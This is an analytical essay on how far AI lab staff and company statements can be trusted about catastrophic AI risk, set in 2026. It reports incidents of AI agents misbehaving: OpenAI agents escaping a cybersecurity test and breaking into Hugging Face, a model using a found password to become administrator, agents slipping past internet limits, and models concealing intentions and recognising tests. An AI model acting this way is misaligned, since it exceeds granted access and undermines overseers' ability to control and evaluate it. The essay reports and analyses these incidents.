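If someone is waiting for rare bad news, her estimate of the risk should usually drift down a little and occasionally jump. There is also a limit to how often it can rise a lot. If she starts at 5%, the chance that she ever reaches 20% is at most one in four, because a one-in-four chance of 20% already contributes the full 5% to the average of her possible later estimates.

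A steady rise in insiders' estimates therefore needs explaining. The evidence may have been worse than a sensible person would have expected. Lab staff all see much the same events, so a single bad year could raise thousands of estimates at once, and an event with a one-in-four chance is not very surprising. Such a rise would also be weak evidence that the danger is real. In the example, the engineer's estimate would on average rise to 17% if AI were heading for catastrophe and fall to 9% if it weren't.

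Insiders may also grow more worried because their initial estimates of risk were too low. leogao thinks the median person at a lab underpredicts both AI progress and misbehaviour. If so, people who repeat this mistake would be unpleasantly surprised each year, though they ought to correct for it in one step instead of waiting for the next surprise. Alternatively, their growing worry may reflect a bias. An engineer who remembers every alarming test and forgets the clean ones will become more worried whatever the models do, and so will one who counts the same result again each time a colleague mentions it.

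These are easier to tell apart if people say in advance how a result would change their views. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this from outside the labs. The essay defines a fourfold gain as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast. It calls this very unlikely, but says that learning it was true would shorten the median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from 4 years away to perhaps 1.3. Few insiders have published anything similar, so when one calls an internal result shocking, outsiders can't check what she had expected.

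### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that work on their own with software tools) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several parties later published accounts of the incident, which makes it a good way to check how far ahead of outsiders staff are.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
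| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has suffered an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports |

The victim disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. For that first week, OpenAI's staff had access to the evidence only in that their employer's computers held the records. After 20 July, some of them knew more than the public did. But the most striking details, such as METR's finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, came from investigations that took until late August. Insiders were ahead of the public by about five weeks at most, and for part of that time they were still finding out what had happened. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage in August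 and September.

Anthropic's incidents show a longer delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that on 30 July the company reported three cases of unauthorised access by its models. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations involved dated back to April. If so, at least three months passed between the earliest evaluation and the announcement, though this doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic had read the logs in that time.

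Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, published in August, quotes a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the labs think about scaling up safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios he had heard that researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread and longer-standing than they first thought. If both accounts are right, the incident surprised lab staff, so they can't have had much private warning of it.

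The commentator Andrew Curran has a different impression. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, he wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at labs began to shift in June, before the intrusion, because of increasingly persistent models and what staff saw in internal tests. If he is right, insiders changed their views on private evidence a month before the public had any. But he was describing his own acquaintances, and his comment appeared in coverage of a report published in late November, when hindsight made it easy to see June as the start of a shift. In July more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, which could reflect either a shift in June or a reaction to the intrusion. Dated forecasts from a few of the people he knows would be better evidence than his comment or the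 letter.

Nobody seems to have asked the same group of outsiders for a risk estimate before the attack and again after the reports, so we don't know whether the disclosure changed their estimates. Public reactions are a poor substitute. In the same August article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems, but his organisation had wanted limits on AI long before July. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees sounding the alarm. His remark shows that insiders' testimony attracts attention in Washington, but not whether anyone there now thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

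### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to an experiment, because its researchers had much of the access that staff have, but not the job, shares or years among colleagues. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It takes no payment from the labs, although they give it free use of their models. From 12 August to 29 October it studied data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff.

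METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. So people who began with outsiders' expectations moved towards what Anthropic's staff had been saying.

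Unreleased models contributed only part of that change. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 for its speed-up alongside Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure on the same kind of index, 1.9, is higher because it includes newer models. An outsider could have made most of the change using the published estimate. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa had made a similar estimate from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and doubling a researcher's output need not double the pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power.

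But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence shows. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

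In this case, the private evidence seems to have refined the public account more than it changed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, using the private data, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Readers of the public version weren't far wrong about the number, but they couldn't know how close it was to two.

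Access didn't make METR more alarmed about everything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Something other than evidence could also have influenced METR, because two Anthropic researchers met its team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR was estimating the speed of progress, so someone can accept its figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

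Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. He argues that people with inside information had been warning loudly for months, so outsiders should have guessed what that information was like. As in the engineer's case, an outsider who expects to agree with the insiders after seeing their evidence should move towards their view now, by an amount that depends on how much she trusts them.

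### "The more senior the employee, the more concerned"

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight safety team, made this remark in September. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he was responding to Coxon's resignation and speaking for himself. If senior people see more private evidence, and that evidence is alarming, we should expect this pattern.

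But senior people also tend to have joined early. In the earlier example of a growing lab, the founding group puts the risk at 30% and later recruits put it at 5%. If nobody has changed their mind, and the founding group makes up 60% of senior staff and 10% of junior staff, the senior average is 20% and the junior average is 7.5%. Concern would rise with rank even though access had no effect on anyone.

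Wealth also complicates the comparison, because senior staff generally own more shares. If owning shares made people deny the danger, we would expect the most senior staff to be the least worried, which would contradict Marks's account. His account is still compatible with shareholders accepting the danger but denying that it calls for slowing down. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

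Some of Mills's sources disagree with Marks. Several lab employees told her that executives, the most senior people at the labs, had become out of touch with the severity of the safety risks. Both accounts could be true. Marks, who leads a safety team, may have had senior researchers in mind. Or executives may worry a great deal about extinction in general while knowing less than the engineers about a model's recent behavior. If so, people in the middle of the company have the most access to raw results, and seniority is a poor measure of access.

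A fairer comparison would be between staff hired in the same year with similar amounts of equity, such as a senior researcher who tests unreleased models and a senior lawyer who doesn't. If the researchers were consistently more worried, access would be a more likely explanation than early hiring or wealth, although the two professions might have viewed the risk differently before joining.

### What close work with models gets wrong

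Insiders can also be too impressed by their inside information. leogao lists this among the pressures on safety researchers at labs, and some evidence supports it.

In October, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated in informal polls on its chat system that the model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier staff survey was little guide to the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In its early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do tasks when they could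 use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) later found signs of a real speed-up with newer tools, but couldn't tell how large it was.

Insiders also overlook things. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During that time, staff would have had no better reason than anyone else to trust that safeguard.

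Accurate inside information can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In November 2024, OpenAI employees who had tried an unreleased model codenamed Orion reportedly found it a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* cited this, along with similar remarks by Ilya Sutskever, as a sign that AI was stalling. The employees seem to have been right about what they saw. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's published scores for the first stage of training hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But the models kept improving through later stages of training and by learning to reason at length, so an outsider who ignored the leak and extrapolated from public benchmarks would have made a better forecast.

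The Orion leak made AI look less impressive, and daily work with models often has the same effect. An engineer watches her model misread instructions, refer to a file that doesn't exist and fail at something it did correctly yesterday. She also knows the ordinary causes of incidents that newspaper readers may picture as escapes. In the cases Anthropic reported on 30 July, its models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

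An engineer's familiarity with her model could make her better calibrated or complacent, since it is hard to fear something she spends all day correcting. Marcus thinks the ordinary failures are themselves the danger. In his view, it hardly matters whether models are "smart", because they lack the common sense to refrain from harm and companies have connected them to the internet anyway. An engineer who finds her model's silly mistakes reassuring would have to explain why they would be harmless in a system with access to other people's computers.

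## Company statements: whether commercial interest inflates or deflates the stated risk

Much of what outsiders hear about the dangers of AI comes from the labs' blog posts, legal filings and chief executives' essays. Exaggerating the danger may help a company advertise the power of its models, attract investors or obtain rules that burden smaller rivals. But alarm can also invite regulation and lawsuits and make customers nervous, so a company may have reasons to play the danger down. Its statements may therefore put the risk higher or lower than insiders believe it is.

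### The charge of exaggeration

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge on 22 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's listing. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that he wrote that Dario Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Anyone can download and run an open model, so open models compete with those Anthropic sells as a service. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated banning open models.

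LeCun sometimes accuses Amodei of self-delusion rather than deceit. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, he called the drama "BS from self-delusion", according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’* reports that, in a dispute about job losses, he said people like Amodei were deluded or biased by an interest in "magnifying the impact of their work". Deliberate exaggeration would make Amodei's stated estimate of the risk higher than the one he holds, whereas self-delusion would make both estimates too high through motivated reasoning.

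The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and turns them into fears. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports a newer label, "doom marketing", which critics use for the idea that Anthropic presents its products as so good that they're bad. Some of these critics have interests of their own. LeCun founded a company that is developing a different kind of AI. Jensen Huang, who mocks Amodei for thinking AI "so scary that only they should do it", runs Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who builds models. A leaked memo that Business Today attributes to the chief revenue officer of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, describes Anthropic's narrative as "built on fear".

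The advertising argument works better for some warnings than for others. A warning that AI could kill everyone combines two claims, that AI will be extremely powerful and that its makers may fail to control it. The first claim helps to sell a model, but the second makes it harder to sell to customers such as banks, which want software that follows instructions. The second claim doesn't obviously appeal to investors either. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raises the question of whether the labs can keep growing (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

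Commercial interest could more plausibly inflate warnings about misuse, because a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is also praising the model. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave access only to selected partners, including the US government. Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, argues that this model was the main reason the Trump administration considered reviewing new models before release, after a year of dismissing such rules. He adds that Anthropic kept publishing Mythos's test scores while the public couldn't use it. Anthropic's claim may still have been accurate, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped their test by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

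### Rules that would suit the largest labs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have started with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more transparent. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

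The economic argument is that an audit costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator. That would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue if every quarter matched its third, when it took in $16.8 billion. For a start-up with revenue of $100 million, the same bill would be twice its revenue. Legal liability for the harm a product does, by contrast, grows with sales, and Townhall objects that Amodei's proposals leave it out.

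This argument assumes that the same audit would apply to everyone. If the law exempts small developers, as Clark suggests, the cost falls on the labs that asked for the law. Townhall considers Meta the competitor with the most to lose, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. A rule that treats open release itself as unsafe would hurt Meta, however. Amodei gave a reason for such a rule in 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a company can't monitor or withdraw a model after releasing it in an uncontrolled manner. LeCun's charge therefore depends on whether the rules Anthropic supports restrict open models that have no dangerous abilities.

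A danger may be real even if a rule against it would profit Anthropic. The economist Bruce Yandle described how both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who wanted customers, supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right. Townhall also points out that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, pay for much of the movement that demands AI regulation. But Tallinn's concern predates his investment, as he co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed.

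### The charge of playing it down

The labs have lost political support because of their warnings. Donald Trump called their executives' concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Huang said that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Politicians who believe the warnings may be an even bigger problem for the companies. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI. A company that stirs up alarm to get light rules of its own design can't ensure that it gets them.

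Lawsuits and insurance also give companies reasons to say less about risk. After a disaster, a plaintiff could use a chief executive's estimate of the risk to show that the company knew about it. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

A company can play down the danger of AI without denying it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a January review of an essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz took the essay's main message to be that AI might kill everyone and people should take that seriously, but not too seriously, and without speaking too plainly or calling for anything too costly. He objected most to Amodei's use of "doomerism" for a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk, which he thought lowered the status of everyone more worried than Amodei. Mowshowitz is one of those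 people, so almost any moderate statement from a lab will look to him like an understatement. Anthropic's August risk report is a better example because it doesn't depend on a critic's estimate of the risk. Its public version made the speed-up from AI sound smaller than the private version did.

The two positions predict different behaviour:

| | If labs exaggerate | If labs play it down |
|---|---|---|
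| Audience | The most vivid warnings go to investors, customers and lawmakers | Those audiences get the mildest warnings |
| Timing | Warnings multiply before a share sale or a vote | Warnings become rarer or vaguer before a share sale |
| Costs | Companies warn loudly and take few costly precautions | Companies take precautions and describe them as routine |

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages list "risk factors", the things that could harm an investment. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the sentence that made headlines, which describes concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or give them a high degree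 of autonomy.

US securities law gives an AI company good reason to warn of a disaster whether or not its managers are worried about one. A company selling shares to the public has to describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. The law hardly ever punishes a company for warning too much. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that ruined the share price but left the courts working, and expected the company to lose $5 billion in lawsuits if it had not mentioned the risk. Leaving out the warning would have an expected cost of $5 million, while including it would cost almost nothing.

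The State of AI, a newsletter, is only partly right that Anthropic's prospectus is more serious evidence than the company's earlier warnings. It argues that talk of extinction was easy and commercially useful for five years, whereas in a prospectus the company makes a legal representation of what its managers believe could go wrong. Liability does make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but it does not protect against exaggeration.

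The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors is also poor evidence of alarm. Anthropic used about 69,800 words on risk factors and Meta 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology few people see as a threat to civilisation, used 50,400 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary matters, such as its dependence on a few large customers, a shortage of computing power and local opposition to data centres.

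The sentence about existential risk is far less common. In September Reuters, which had seen a draft, reported that few if any companies had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction. How much the sentence should change an outsider's view depends on how likely a company would be to include it without believing it. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the managers put the risk at 10% or consider it negligible. If worried managers would include the sentence 95% of the time and unworried ones 70%, reading it should raise her probability that the managers are worried from 50% to 58%. If unworried managers would include it only 20% of the time, her probability should rise to 83%.

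Other companies have left such warnings out, but that is little reason to prefer the lower figure, because Anthropic's position was unusual. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, and Anthropic's staff had given estimates of their own. If the prospectus had left out the warning, a shareholder suing after a disaster could have cited those statements and would have had an excellent case. So the sentence is mostly evidence that Anthropic had talked about the danger before, which outsiders already knew.

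The filing's wording fits the second position better than the first. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats keeping AI under control as a prosaic problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing attributes the worry to people in general and adds that it exists even "within our organization". That phrase is strange given that the chief executive has put the risk at between 10% and 25%.

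Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expected such agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The equivalent warning in the prospectus is that models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Prospective investors got the milder version, which is the reverse of what the exaggeration theory predicts. However, lawyers tend to tone down any document, and investors could easily find Amodei's version online.

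The more specific admissions are harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are trying to do, and that it may become less able to measure their safety as a result. It also said that it is less able to assess models that recognise when they are being tested. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator and had accessed someone's personal information. It said it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Customers who give Claude their data will not welcome these disclosures, and competitors can use them in sales pitches.

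Anthropic also listed the public's reaction as a risk to its business. It wrote that a serious incident at any lab, even one that did not involve its own models, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that harm the company. Taken literally, this contradicts the idea that alarm is good for sales. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can reply that Anthropic fears rules written by others and wants the ones it proposes itself. Both can be true, since the same alarm could produce either kind of rules.

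### The September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he did not ask anyone to stop training them. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what badly controlled agents would do. He proposed placing permanent outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, then agreeing on standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with other governments, including China's. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

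Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the ways people read the essay, from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's listing to nowhere near enough. The dates do look suspicious:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces that it has filed confidentially for a listing |
| Days later | Anthropic suggests that the world might benefit from slower AI development |
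| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings might be PR and marketing as Anthropic and OpenAI moved toward stock market listings. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports her remark, and also that AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei's essay. If he meant to excite investors, the essay seems to have had the opposite effect.

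The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weak evidence that its listing motivated them. The company prepared the listing in the same summer that AI agents began breaking into other people's computers, so a sincere company would also have warned more often in September than in March. Amodei had also been warning long before there was a listing to promote. He testified to the Senate in 2023 and had worked on AI's risks as early as 2016. If he has exaggerated since GPT-2, as LeCun charges, the listing can't explain the warnings, though it could have made an old habit worse.

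The content of Amodei's request is more revealing than its timing. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow. The argument works even if his concern is genuine. The leading company loses less from a joint slowdown than its rivals, which need time and fast progress to catch up. Sacks made the point more sharply in a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can simply slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He told them to stop pretending that they need permission, an antitrust exemption, or evaluators to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier.

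If rivals agree to limit how fast they improve their products, a court may treat them as a cartel. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a request for a waiver to allow talks about such limits. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

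But neither company can slow the frontier alone, since the other would take the lead. Sacks's challenge is therefore strongest when he addresses it to both companies together, but a joint slowdown raises the antitrust problem he tells them to ignore. A single lab can still slow down on its own and accept the loss, though on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't.

A statement against interest is more credible because making it harms the speaker. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown only partly qualifies. It upset the White House and the stock market two months before Anthropic needed the goodwill of officials and investors, but a joint slowdown would also have protected Anthropic's lead. A promise that Anthropic would slow down on its own would have hurt the company much more and been far better evidence.

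Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, apparently in response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It said that its call for a slower pace concerned models able to automate AI research entirely, which it expected to become possible soon. This is consistent with the essay, but it also means that the restraint Amodei recommends would not yet have kept Anthropic from releasing any product. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes its customers' growing use, and so its revenue, to new models. Amodei's first reason to slow down was recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz sees at the core of Anthropic's business plan.

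*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, rather than being a fixed probability. This is probably the most commercially useful belief a safety-minded lab could spread. If the danger is small, nobody needs a careful company, and if it is large whatever anyone does, nobody should build AI at all. A company that sells carefulness does best when people think that AI from a careless lab has, say, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its own AI has a 2% chance. Amodei's claim is very plausible, but an outsider should look for commercial bias in Anthropic's statements there, more than in the headline estimate of 10–25%.

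### Pauses and withheld models

A company that believes its warnings should be willing to lose money over them. Losing money proves something only if a company that didn't believe them would not have done the same. Write $C$ for what a pause costs, $G$ for the goodwill it earns, $p$ for the company's estimate of the chance that pausing prevents a disaster, and $L$ for what that disaster would cost the company. It pauses if

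$$G+pL>C$$

If the goodwill a company earns by pausing is worth less than the pause costs, pausing is evidence that the company sees some danger. Suppose a pause would cost $1 billion, earn $300 million of goodwill, and prevent a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion. The company will pause only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 1.4%. If the goodwill were worth more than $1 billion, the company would pause even if it saw no danger, so the pause wouldn't be evidence of what it believes about the risk.

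OpenAI has paused the most. It wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that had slipped past internet restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed US government sites. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in safety evaluations.

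If new models bring in revenue, as Anthropic told its investors, OpenAI gave up sales by holding one back days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Sam Altman signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its own stock market listing amid the safety risks. A company that talked up danger only to sell shares would be unlikely to delay the sale because of that danger, although a poor market or weak accounts could also explain a delay.

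The pauses show a belief that AI agents can fail in damaging ways. Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that after Hugging Face it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed something its agents had done. A model that ignores the limits on its authority is a defective product, and a car maker would also postpone a car whose brakes failed in tests. So $L$ in the inequality can consist entirely of lawsuits and lost customers. An engineer who gives extinction a 0.01% chance could have recommended all of these pauses.

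A lab gives up less by withholding a model from the public if its own staff can keep using it. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use over the summer. It lost the revenue from selling the model but kept the model's help with coding and research, which may be worth more. A stronger signal of concern would be for a lab to stop using such a model itself while its rivals kept using theirs. Anthropic came closer to this in August, when it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

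The costliest thing Anthropic is known to have done on principle was to refuse the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers however the courts rule. This counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, since a company hoping that officials will write rules in its favour would not normally antagonise them. It also shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle. But the dispute had little to do with extinction, so it doesn't show whether the company's leaders privately put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 2%.

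Low spending on safety suggests that company statements may inflate the risk. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in a sample week in July about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. A company that took a 10–25% chance of catastrophe seriously might be expected to spend more. The share of computing power understates the effort if safety researchers need fewer chips than people who train large models, and one week is a small sample. Still, Anthropic told investors that safety work is resource-intensive and has unclear returns, which sounds more like concern about expense than fear of catastrophe.

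The labs' statements about extinction have been stronger than their actions to prevent it, while their precautions have more closely matched what they have seen their agents do. The exaggeration theory predicts this gap between words and actions, but we would equally expect it from people who sincerely believe that stopping alone would only help a less careful rival. The evidence on what companies tell different audiences favours the opposite theory, that they play down the danger to people whose money they need. Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI were also more alarmed in private than their employers were in public, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale exaggeration.

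### How investors respond

Both theories assume that investors react to a lab's warnings, which should raise its value if danger attracts investors and lower it if danger scares them away.

In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that US companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them in their annual reports and that share prices reflected the information, which suggests that investors take risk factors into account. But those were ordinary business risks such as lawsuits, and a shareholder can protect herself against them by buying shares in other companies instead. Selling Anthropic's shares does nothing to protect her from extinction, so she has little reason to pay less for them because of that risk.

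Anthropic's listing is weak evidence of how risk warnings affect a company's valuation, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company without them. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price rose on the first day. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, though in September some owners had hoped for more than $2 trillion. The warnings may have contributed to the difference, but so may slower revenue growth in the third quarter.

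Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers can run an event study, comparing the price just before and just after each safety announcement and subtracting the movement of similar companies' shares. A single announcement won't be enough. The price fell by about 16% between the close of the first day and 24 November, three trading days later, so an effect of one or two points would be undetectable. If the price typically moves 5% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over 20 announcements would have a standard error of about 1.1%. Researchers should analyse warnings about misuse separately from warnings about loss of control. If the doom-marketing theory is right, the share price should rise when Anthropic announces that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but there is no reason to expect a rise when it announces that a model disobeyed.

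## Whether staff say in public what they believe in private

Fewer lawyers check employees' posts than a company's prospectus, but employees also have reasons to say things they don't believe. They may want to protect their jobs or teams, or to agree with worried colleagues they admire.

### Exit agreements and quieter pressures

The most direct reason for staff to stay silent is a contract. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an extremely broad non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused stood to lose vested equity, which people who leave a company normally keep. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

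OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Outsiders counting critical statements by former employees should therefore give little weight to the silence of those who left before then. Four of the eight OpenAI complaints that El Observador lists for 2024 date from 31 May or later, so some may have appeared that year because people had become free to speak.

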